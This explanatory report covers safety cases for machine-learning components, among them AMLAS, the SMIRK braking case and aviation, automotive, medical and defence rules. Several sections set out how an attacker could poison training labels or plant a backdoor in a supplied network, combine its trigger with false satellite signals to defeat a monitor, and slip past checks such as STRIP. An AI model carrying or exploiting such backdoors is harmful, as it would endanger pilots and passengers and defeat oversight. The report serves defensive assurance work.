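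The four properties need different evidence. For relevance, Hawkins and colleagues require an analysis of the gap between the data and the real environment, including anything a simulator leaves out. For completeness, engineers search systematically for missing combinations of conditions and explain why each gap is acceptable. They can support accuracy by training the annotators and checking a random sample of labels, and balance by counting examples of each class and condition. Data that fall short may still be acceptable if the engineers can justify the shortfall, for example because they could not reasonably film small children running in front of fast cars.

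The stages connect each piece of data to a hazard. If the runway team has data from only six approaches to snow-covered concrete at night, a reviewer can trace the shortage to the requirement for 50 approaches per combination, then to the limit on missed runways, and then to the hazard that pilots follow a poor estimate without knowing it is poor.

The whole chain depends on AMLAS's explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers identified the right safety requirements. The engineers have to justify this assumption in the safety case for the wider system. If they considered only bad weather and broken sensors, the AMLAS argument will not cover attackers, however carefully the team completes it. Paterson and colleagues also list as an open question how developers can justify the four data properties from a safety point of view.

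### SMIRK: a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first full AMLAS safety case from outside the University of York. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that differ too much from the training images, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

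The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking. The driver can do almost nothing about that, and a crash could be fatal.

They chose very easy conditions: a rural road on a clear day with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even so, they wrote 20 data requirements. For instance, no image could contain more than one pedestrian, and the data had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and every pace up to 15 km/h. To meet the requirements, the team simulated 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures, and another 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

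No pedestrian figure appears in more than one of the three data sets, which makes the final test demanding. The network was trained on three adults, and the child and the road worker appear only in the verification data. But this also means that the three sets meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian only when taken together, and the training data alone do not.

Engineers from a separate company ran the final test on about 209,000 images:

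| Measure | Limit used in the test | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither SMIRK with the anomaly detector nor the network alone meets every requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK does once the detector is included. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image runs have no more than one miss, so the limit in the last row should be 1% instead of 3%. SMIRK exceeds that limit with the anomaly detector. The network alone would meet it, but produces too many false detections.

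The results for the road worker are more worrying. The anomaly detector raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600. For the woman in the same test, misses rose only from 74 to 87. (The published table lists his results under male pedestrians, but he is the only man in the verification data.) The detector is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, and it probably rejected him because nobody in the training data looked like him. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter.

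None of this showed up when the team tested the complete system. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of them with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a simple shape. But the 25 scenarios came from 2,430 possible combinations, so the tests could easily miss a fault that affects 4% of the images of one figure.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated scenes contain only what somebody scripts, so the network was trained on very few examples of objects other than pedestrians. All the human figures have the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

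They also left out attacks entirely, because ISO 21448, the automotive standard they followed alongside AMLAS, excludes them. Some of their choices would still make poisoning difficult. Scripts can regenerate every image, the simulator supplies the labels, and the team trained the pedestrian detector without a pretrained model. But the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, because the industrial partners feared liability. That would help an attacker, since investigators would need the record after an insider attack.

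### Adding poisoning to the argument

Poisoned data, especially clean-label images, could meet all four of AMLAS's requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The simplest remedy is to add a fifth claim that nobody has maliciously altered the data.

One claim in the data stage isn't enough, because an attacker can also interfere at later stages. Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a stop-sign detector, and in the learning stage their engineers start from a network previously used on an autonomous truck. They record that they chose it because the driving scenes are similar. That similarity is a good reason to expect the network to learn quickly, but it isn't evidence that the network is free of backdoors. In the verification stage, a dishonest annotator could also have labelled the test images. In the deployment stage, someone could replace the parameter file.

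British engineers have argued for more than a decade that safety cases should cover security threats, and they call the result a security-informed safety case. *Security-informed safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, describes a safety case as "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue in *Security informed safety* that a significant part of an existing case has to change.

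The runway detector shows why adding a security chapter to a safety case is not enough. Its safety case relies on the detector and the monitor failing independently. If an attack is possible, the team needs evidence of that independence. The test reports also need protection from forgery. Security measures can themselves create hazards. Shutting down the display whenever a file fails its hash check does no harm at the gate, but two miles from the runway it could leave the pilots without guidance.

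Joint assurance of safety and security has lagged in practice behind the principle. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, offers a framework for a joint argument because little guidance existed on how to structure one. *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements*, an undated UK government advisory, notes that interest in joint assurance has not yet produced useful tools and practice in British defence. Finding the relevant rules also takes work. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that regulations often don't label their security requirements as such, and describes a machine-learning model trained to identify them.

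### Faults that somebody chooses

Conventional hazard analysis deals with random faults, such as a worn-out relay, and systematic ones, such as a mistake in the code. These faults are no more likely to appear at the worst possible moment than at any other, but an attacker can choose that moment. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of an attacker who sends false data to a vehicle's speed planner and makes the vehicle stop in the middle of a junction.

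Attackers can also combine faults that would rarely occur together. Engineers can study such combinations with a fault tree, which joins causes with gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. For the runway detector, the unwanted event requires a missed runway AND a monitor that fails to warn:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

An attacker could make the runway detector and its monitor fail at once. Someone who has planted a backdoor in the detector could put the trigger beside a runway and broadcast false satellite signals that place the aircraft somewhere else. The detector would miss the runway, and the monitor would not warn the pilots because the false position has no runway nearby.

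To include this, analysts add an attack branch under an OR gate. Below it is an AND gate with the attacker's steps: plant the backdoor, place the object and falsify the signals. If *a* is the chance per approach that all three succeed, and such an attack always leads to the hazard, the total becomes

(1 − a)/100,000 + a

Any value of *a* above zero exceeds the limit, because accidental failures already use all of it. If the designers reserve half the limit for attacks, the detector may miss only 1 runway in 20,000, and it must complete about 59,900 approaches without a miss instead of about 29,960.

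Recent work on fault trees for learned components still concentrates on accidents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) traces hazards of a self-parking car to conditions such as fog, darkness, sun angle and speed. The resulting Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, updates a confidence score as the car drives. Because the score is based on those conditions, it would probably stay high if someone triggered a backdoor on a clear day.

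System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, does not need probabilities. Analysts draw the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it too early or too late, or applied it for the wrong length of time. Then they look for reasons the controller might do so. An extension, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate interference to the possible reasons.

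One unsafe action for the runway display is to show an old estimate without a warning. It might do this because glare hid the runway, an annotator poisoned the labels, or somebody falsified the satellite signals. One rule could cover all three cases: the display shall warn the pilots whenever the camera has not confirmed its estimate for five seconds. The rule needs only a clock, which an attacker cannot reach through the training data or the satellite signals. However, pilots would see the warning on many hazy approaches and might learn to ignore it, and a backdoor that reported a runway in the wrong place would keep resetting the clock.

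STPA-Sec tends to find more ways for an attack to cause harm than a fault tree does, but it doesn't rank them. A fault tree can rank them if the analysts have probabilities for the events. The two work well together because analysts can use STPA-Sec to identify branches for the tree, then use the tree to see which combinations defeat a safeguard.

### An argument about the runway data

Suppose the team films its own approaches, pays contractors to label them and starts from a supplier's pretrained network. Its top claim is that nobody maliciously altered the data used to train the runway detector. The team should state which attackers it has considered, in this case outsiders with ordinary resources and any one dishonest employee or contractor.

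| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: every image comes from the team's own flights | Flight records match the time and position of each image, and the team signs images on arrival | Somebody altered images on the aircraft's recorder before the team signed them | Flights without a second recorder |
| Custody: nobody has changed a file since then without a record | The hashes match a list kept outside the team | The person who changed a file also changed the list | Two people working together, or a stolen key |
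| Labelling: no annotator deliberately gave a false label | Annotators sign their labels, and others relabel a random sample without seeing them | A few hundred false labels could escape the sample | Changes too subtle for people to recognise |
| Training: nothing else shaped the model | An auditor repeats the training and gets the same parameters | The supplier's network already contained a backdoor | Backdoors that no available scan recognises |

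The team can reduce each doubt with extra equipment or work. A second recorder on some flights would let it compare two copies of the same images. If another department kept its own copy of the hash list, one person could no longer change both the images and the list.

The labelling doubt is harder to reduce. If 250 of the 1.92 million images are poisoned, a checker who recognises every poisoned image must examine about 23,000 randomly chosen images for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A checker who recognises only 14% of them, roughly the rate for professional annotators in the experiment on clean-label images, must examine about 164,000. Missing runway labels should be easier to see than the changes in that experiment, so the true figure is probably between the two.

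The sub-claim about training is the weakest, because an auditor who repeats the training run also reproduces any backdoor in the supplied network. The team could remove this doubt by training from scratch, but it would then have to film far more approaches.

All four sub-claims could also fail together. If one administrator runs the image store, the labelling tool and the training computers, that person could defeat every check in the table. A reviewer should therefore ask who could falsify each item of evidence, as well as whether the evidence is good.

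Given these doubts, the team can claim only that it looked for specified kinds of alteration by specified kinds of attacker, using checks of known strength, and found none. This is weaker than claiming that nobody altered the data. The test set needs a similar argument, because the limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on test labels that somebody could also have changed.

### Can anyone put a probability on an attack?

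The weaker claim is no use to an engineer who has to fill in *a* in the fault tree. Whether anybody can give such a number is the main dispute over including attacks in a safety case. It helps to break the number into steps:

P(harm) = P(someone tries) × P(they alter the data) × P(nobody notices) × P(the alteration causes the hazard)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

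Supporters of numerical estimates point out that safety limits are themselves numbers. A developer who leaves attacks out of the calculation has in effect set their probability to zero, which is surely wrong. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes a similar point about the quality of test data, warning that a numerical argument can overestimate safety if it leaves out a relevant factor. Even a rough range can help a team decide whether to spend its money on relabelling or on a second recorder. Some of the steps can also be measured, for example by planting altered images and counting how many the team's checks find.

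Nobody can measure the first step in this way. To show with 95% confidence that attacks affect fewer than 5 approaches in a million, which is half the limit for the hazard, the team would need about 600,000 approaches without an attack. A large airline could fly that many in a year, but they would all use the same model and face the same possible attackers, so they are closer to one observation than to 600,000. A year without attacks may also lead a waiting attacker to act, for example if the airline has relaxed its checks.

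The alternative is to grade attackers by what they can do. IEC 62443, a set of security standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels, which run from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Grades for the runway detector might look like this:

| Attacker | Possible action | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | Overwrites labels by mistake | Hash checks and backups |
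| Dishonest annotator | Leaves runways out of a few hundred labels | Signed labels and a large relabelled sample |
| Skilled group | Makes clean-label changes and bribes several people | Separate control of each stage, filters and scans |
| State | Plants a backdoor at the supplier and falsifies satellite signals | Training from scratch and an independent safeguard |

Like an assurance level, a grade can be set without estimating a rate. The weakness is that choosing a grade still involves judging likelihood. A team that decides no state would attack its runway detector has made such a judgement without writing down a number. Grades also go out of date as attacks get easier. Large data sets quickly came to look more vulnerable after the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack, whatever the size of the data set.

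A more cautious approach is to design the system as if poisoning had succeeded. The first three probabilities are then 1, and the engineers work only on the last. They assume that the detector has a backdoor and ask whether the pilots would still get a warning. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, supports this in general terms by recommending a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

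This approach spares the team from having to prove that nobody altered 1.92 million images, but it requires a safeguard that the same attacker can't defeat. Some systems have none. For example, a weapon that recognises vehicles by camera may have no other way to tell friend from enemy. Engineers also can't assume that every part has been compromised, because they would have nothing left to rely on. They have to decide which parts to trust, which again requires judging what an attacker could do.

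*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes comparative arguments, which may partly solve this problem. The team could argue that poisoning the detector is no easier than jamming the landing aids that airliners already use. Regulators have accepted the existing risk, so the team would not need an absolute figure for the risk of poisoning. Lee and colleagues caution that such comparisons rest on weaker logic than a traditional safety case. The comparison could also mislead here, because jamming affects aircraft in one area, while a backdoor would be present on every aircraft in the fleet, wherever it flies.

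The argument against using a single number for *a* seems strong, because no evidence could support a number for the first step. There are good reasons to measure the middle steps, but too few teams seem to do it. For a hazard that could kill, it seems safest to assume that someone will attempt an attack, use attacker grades to decide how much protection the data need, and add an independent safeguard wherever one is available.

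### Confirmation bias and explicit doubts

A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She would rather they look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and an independent adviser had not stopped them.

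SMIRK's 3% limit is a much milder example. It may be a simple slip, but it favoured the conclusion the team hoped to reach, and independent testing and formal document reviews did not catch it. Outsiders can find it only because Borg and colleagues published everything, which few companies do.

The main reply to Leveson's criticism is to write doubts into the argument. In their Assurance 2.0 method, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call these doubts defeaters, meaning specific reasons why a claim might be false or a step might not follow. Each defeater stays in the diagram until somebody answers it or openly accepts it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an argument that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. One possible defeater is that part of the argument considers only financial harm. The paper treats the unanswered defeaters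 as proof that the argument is incomplete.

The column of strongest doubts in the runway data table is a short list of defeaters. Writing them down forced the team to give up its original claim. But people can list only the doubts they think of. A team that forgot about low sun when writing its requirements could forget it again when listing doubts. Authors may also prefer doubts they already know how to answer.

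Other people should therefore write at least some of the defeaters. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case for completeness and verify that its evidence is authentic. The example of the Nimrod adviser shows that formal independence is not enough, so the outsiders also need a way to prove the team wrong. For the runway data, they could secretly alter 100 images before the checks begin, record each one, and remove them all before training. If the checks find only 14, they have missed 86, a weakness the team would not have chosen to write into its safety case.

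## What regulators and standards ask for

External assessors need agreed guidance on what a safety case should contain. For machine-learning components, most of that guidance is still in draft. As of early December 2026, European makers of aircraft or medical devices have detailed expectations to consult for their training data, but the rules that would make those expectations compulsory are either unfinished or do not yet apply.

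The documents also differ in legal force. A law binds everyone it addresses. A regulator's "acceptable means of compliance" is one way to satisfy a law, and a developer may propose another. An industry standard such as DO-178C is voluntary, but once a regulator recognises it, few developers argue for an alternative. Guidance papers and drafts are not binding, although regulators can use them to decide what to ask.

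### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The AI Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation's own rules, so its data and security requirements would reach aircraft mainly through this proposal.

The proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The runway detector would be one of these. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA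 finishes this work, aircraft makers have no AI specification to comply with.

EASA states in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper that it may bring the paper's guidance into a single certification project through a certification review item, a document that deals with a particular issue in that project. The guidance could then have a real effect on that applicant's certification while remaining optional for everyone else.

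The conference paper that EASA presented in September 2026 suggests questions for aviation authorities, which give applicants some idea of what to expect. They include how the developer selected, labelled and protected the data sets, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones. The paper also suggests that an authority decide which documents and test results it needs to see, and which of them it can review itself. Direct review matters for data because an inspector who reads only a summary of the labelling cannot tell whether it was done carefully.

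The same paper applies the usual rule on tool qualification to AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. The paper calls for full and independent verification of any output that an unqualified tool produces for a safety-related activity. A model that labels runway images would seem to fall under this rule, so the team would have to qualify it or have people check all its labels. Checking a random sample would probably not count as full verification.

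### Where EASA puts poisoning

The Concept Paper's data quality requirements include protection against corruption, but EASA treats poisoning mainly as an information security issue. Objective IS-01 requires the developer to identify security risks that could affect safety, for the data sets as well as the system. EASA names poisoning as one threat to consider. Another is evasion, in which small changes to an input cause a large change in the output. A third is the "oracle" attack, in which the attacker sends the model many inputs and studies its outputs, often to prepare for poisoning or evasion.

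Under IS-02, the developer documents how it will reduce each risk, and under IS-03 it must show that the chosen protections work. For both the threats and the protections, EASA refers developers to a December 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report predates the finding that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a model, however large the data set is.

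IS-03 is the hardest of the three to meet. EASA mentions STRIP, a published method, as an example of a suitable check for poisoning. STRIP blends an input with several unrelated images and checks whether the model's output changes from blend to blend. It normally does, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same output. STRIP can therefore flag only inputs that contain the trigger, so it might find poisoned images in the training data but would find nothing in a clean test set, even if the model had a backdoor. It was also designed for models that choose between classes, whereas the runway detector outputs the positions of corners.

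EASA acknowledges that these protections are immature and that no commonly recognised measure has proved effective in all cases. It also expects the protection of a learned component to weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems that can fail safely during an unforeseen attack. This is close to designing the runway display as if poisoning had already succeeded, and it makes the independent monitor more valuable than any single scan of the data.

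### The joint standard, and what it leaves out

EASA's guidance sets objectives, and the industry expects ED-324/ARP6983, the draft from SAE International and EUROCAE, to supply the detailed development process. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE described the limits of its first issue:

| Question | First issue |
|---|---|
| Kind of learning | Supervised only |
| Learning in service | Excluded, so the parameters must stay fixed |
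| Highest assurance level in the air | DAL C |
| Where it applies | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and air traffic systems on the ground |
| Information security | Out of scope |
| Human factors | Out of scope |

The runway detector falls just within the standard's limit because its hazard is classified as major, which corresponds to DAL C. If the safety assessors reclassified the hazard as hazardous, the detector would need DAL B and the team could not use the standard. The committee presents this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

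Companies that would use the standard have objected to its exclusion of information security. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) came from a working group with members from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman. It argues that a nearly faultless implementation of a model is not enough, because risks also come from the data and computers used to train it. Aviation's existing security standards help protect the software on the aircraft, but they do not cover that data or those computers. For ground software, such as air traffic control systems, there was no equivalent security standard.

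The association states that current guidance offers no protection against data poisoning, and it asked the committee to include such protection in the first issue. It also proposed that the effort to safeguard training data should increase with the risk, as assurance levels already do for software. It warned that without agreed guidance, an applicant might be unable to show that its system was secure, in which case regulators could not approve it.

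The reply came about 17 months later, in July 2025, when the European half of the committee approved a subgroup on information security. A month later, the subgroup was still writing its charter, and it planned to compare security concerns with existing standards.

The committee has not yet published the standard. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The security subgroup's separate report assessing concerns has the same target date. Even if both documents appear on time, the first issue of the standard will not contain the protections the association asked for.

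There are reasons to keep the standard's first issue narrow. The committee had enough trouble agreeing on unintentional errors, and developers can use the Concept Paper's security objectives alongside the standard. But two groups then work from separate documents, and the group that assesses attacks may never see the evidence about labels.

### The FAA's position

The FAA has no detailed rules of its own for learned components, but it has set out its direction in a roadmap. The Aerospace Industries Association described a draft of the roadmap in early 2024. The FAA wanted AI used first in low-risk applications and wanted designs that would protect the aircraft if the AI failed, for instance because it had learned the wrong thing. The draft did not specifically address cybersecurity.

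The FAA published the first version later that year as *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters are fixed before service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The roadmap is not binding, so an American applicant still has to agree with the FAA on what evidence a particular project needs. The FAA also intends to rely on industry standards, so the delay to ED-324/ARP6983 matters as much to the FAA as to EASA.

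### What a dishonest annotator would run into

Suppose a contractor deliberately leaves runways out of a few hundred labels. In Europe, four sets of aviation requirements might apply:

| Requirement | Force | Does it reach the contractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Certification rules on aircraft cybersecurity (CS 25.1319, with AMC 20-42) | In force | Doubtful, because they concern unauthorised electronic interaction and the contractor had permission to write labels |
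| Part-IS, on the information security of approved organisations | Law, and binding on design organisations since 16 October 2025 | Yes, in general terms |
| Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 | Guidance | Yes, by naming poisoning |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Only if somebody notices the labels are wrong |

Part-IS is the strongest of these today. It requires an aircraft maker to manage security risks that could affect aviation safety, and a labelling office is an obvious place to look for them. But it was not written for machine learning, so a company could protect its design files and networks well and satisfy an auditor without ever checking who can change a label.

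### The AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 10, the company that develops such a system must have suitable practices for collecting data, recording their origin, labelling and cleaning them, stating what they are supposed to represent, and finding gaps. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also be, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

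These properties are much the same as EASA's, but described in less detail. The article sets no error rates or sample sizes. It does not specify how separate the three sets must be, although the Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the developer must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data and on pretrained components. It is unusual for a statute to name data poisoning, and this one goes further than most technical guidance by also covering pretrained components, such as the supplier's network that is the weakest point in the runway team's argument.

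The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not cover insiders, since an employee is not a third party and a labelling contractor has authorised access. A court might still read the specific words about manipulating training data as covering both, which would fit the law's purpose better, and a careful developer would assume that they do.

### When Articles 10 and 15 apply

The EU changed the timetable in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also changed which products face them directly:

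| Product | How Articles 10 and 15 reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of an electricity or water supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that counts as high-risk | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars and trains | Through each sector's own rules | When the Commission adopts or changes those rules |
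| Systems used only for military purposes | They do not, because the Act exempts them | None |

The first row matters for mission-critical systems that are not obviously dangerous. The Act can treat a component that controls a power network as high-risk even though its failure may not directly injure anyone.

For aircraft and cars, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules about AI safety components. The articles that impose this duty have applied since 27 July 2026, and the new regulation extended them to further parts of aviation law. This wording lets the Commission adapt the requirements, and car makers have nothing to comply with under these articles until it adopts such rules.

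The new regulation also tightened the definition of a safety component. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that stops lift doors closing on a passenger meets this test, but software that only makes the lift's service more efficient does not. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers health or safety, so a developer cannot avoid it just by describing a system as a convenience.

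A company that lawfully sells one unit of a scanner before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A scanner trained on poor data in 2027 could therefore remain on sale to private clinics for years after Article 10 takes effect.

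Medical device makers also do not yet know whether Articles 10 and 15 will apply to them in full. The Commission may limit particular articles, including these two, where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Europe's medical device law has no comparable article on training data, so the Commission should find it difficult to limit Article 10 for these devices.

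### The draft standard on poisoning

Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

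The one that deals with poisoning is CEN/CLC/JTC 21's *prEN 18282*, a draft from the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI. It supports the fifth paragraph of Article 15. The committee sent it out for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the publication date. The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided into the law's five tasks. For the runway team, the five might look like this:

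| Task | Possible measure against false labels |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Give each annotator access only to the images assigned to them |
| Detect | Have somebody relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels |
| Respond | Stop training and isolate everything the suspect annotator touched |
| Resolve | Relabel those images and retrain the detector |
| Control | Keep the independent monitor, so that one bad model cannot mislead the pilots alone |

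The draft also has clauses on acceptance criteria, documentation and testing resistance to poisoning. Its definition of model poisoning includes interference with the training process, so it would cover an attack in which a training company plants a backdoor through its choice of random numbers without altering the data.

The draft standard from CEN/CLC/JTC 21 does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the developer may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft defines risk by the probability and size of a loss, but it allows people to judge the probability subjectively and express it in words. This avoids the dispute over whether the probability of an attack can be quantified. However, a developer could write "unlikely" where the fault tree requires a number, and an assessor would have little to check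 that judgment against.

A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of data sets and is meant to support Article 10. The law addresses unintentional errors and attacks in different articles, and the draft standards follow the same division.

### Cars

ISO/PAS 8800 has the most detailed data requirements for cars, and it is voluntary. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard, and ISO must convert it to another type of document or withdraw it within six years.

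The binding rules concern cybersecurity in general. UN Regulation No. 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale, and to manage risks from suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes false messages sent to the car, corrupted software updates and changes to data stored in the vehicle. It does not mention training data. A manufacturer could include labelling contractors among the suppliers it assesses, much as an aircraft maker could under Part-IS, but no rule requires it to.

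In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design before sale. Those standards contain no requirements for training data. The main checks are investigations, recalls and lawsuits after sale, so outsiders might first examine the evidence about data after a crash.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, so it can question a developer's data directly. It describes what it wants in most detail in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even in final form, but a company that does not follow it still has to persuade the same reviewers by other means.

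Under the draft, the developer should explain where the data came from, how the team cleaned and labelled them, and how well they represent the patients who will use the device. The draft emphasizes the reference standard, the best available answer about each patient, because two radiologists can disagree about the same scan. The developer should also keep test data separate from development data. Test images from different hospitals provide better evidence than new images from the same hospitals, for the same reason that the runway team separates its data by whole runway.

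The cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft guidance lists data poisoning among the threats a developer should consider. The binding law is broader and less specific. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to have processes that keep the devices secure, to plan for newly found weaknesses, and to supply a list of software components. That list does not have to name the data sets used to train a model, so if researchers found poisoned data in a public collection of X-rays, the list would not show which devices used models trained on it.

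### Defence

Military buyers set their own rules, and the main one in the UK is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, from November 2024. It is an internal directive, so it binds the ministry's own teams and applies to suppliers only through their contracts. It treats safety, security and data quality as parts of the same duty to make AI dependable throughout its life. Each project has to work out for itself what that means for labels and images.

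The US Department of Defense's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for auditable data sources. Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A pattern painted on an enemy vehicle to trigger a backdoor in the model is one such countermeasure, but testers are unlikely to guess which pattern the attacker chose.

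The fullest American advice on guarding against data tampering, from the NSA and its partners, is not binding on contractors. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, however, directs the defence department to draw up security requirements for the advanced AI it buys, and lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks.

A dispute in 2026 raised the related question of whether a supplier's power over its own model counts as a security risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

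*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority in the September ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

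The two rulings concern different statutes, and neither found that anyone had tampered with a model. For assurance, it matters when a supplier could make a change. A buyer who holds a fixed copy of the parameters can use hash checks to detect changes made after delivery, but not behaviour that the supplier trained into the model beforehand.

### Where the sectors agree and where they leave gaps

| Sector | Detailed source on data | Its force in early December 2026 | Binding security rule today | Does that rule name training data? |
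|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance | Part-IS | No |
| Cars, EU | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | UN Regulation No. 155 | No |
| Medical devices, EU | AI Act, Article 10 | Law, applying from August 2028 | General security duties in device law | No |
| Medical devices, US | FDA draft of January 2025 | Advice | Section 524B | No |

The civil sectors largely agree that data should suit the intended use, represent operating conditions and be correctly labelled, and that the finished model should be tested fairly. A developer who had met the six runway requirements could reuse much of the reasoning for a car or a scanner.

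They also tend not to set numbers. No published requirement in the table specifies whether a developer should recheck 2,000 labels, as in R4, or the 23,000 or more that a search for poisoning could take. Caution is reasonable because the right number depends on the hazard and on the other safeguards. But a small company may recheck only 2,000 labels in good faith, and its regulator would have no agreed ground for objecting.

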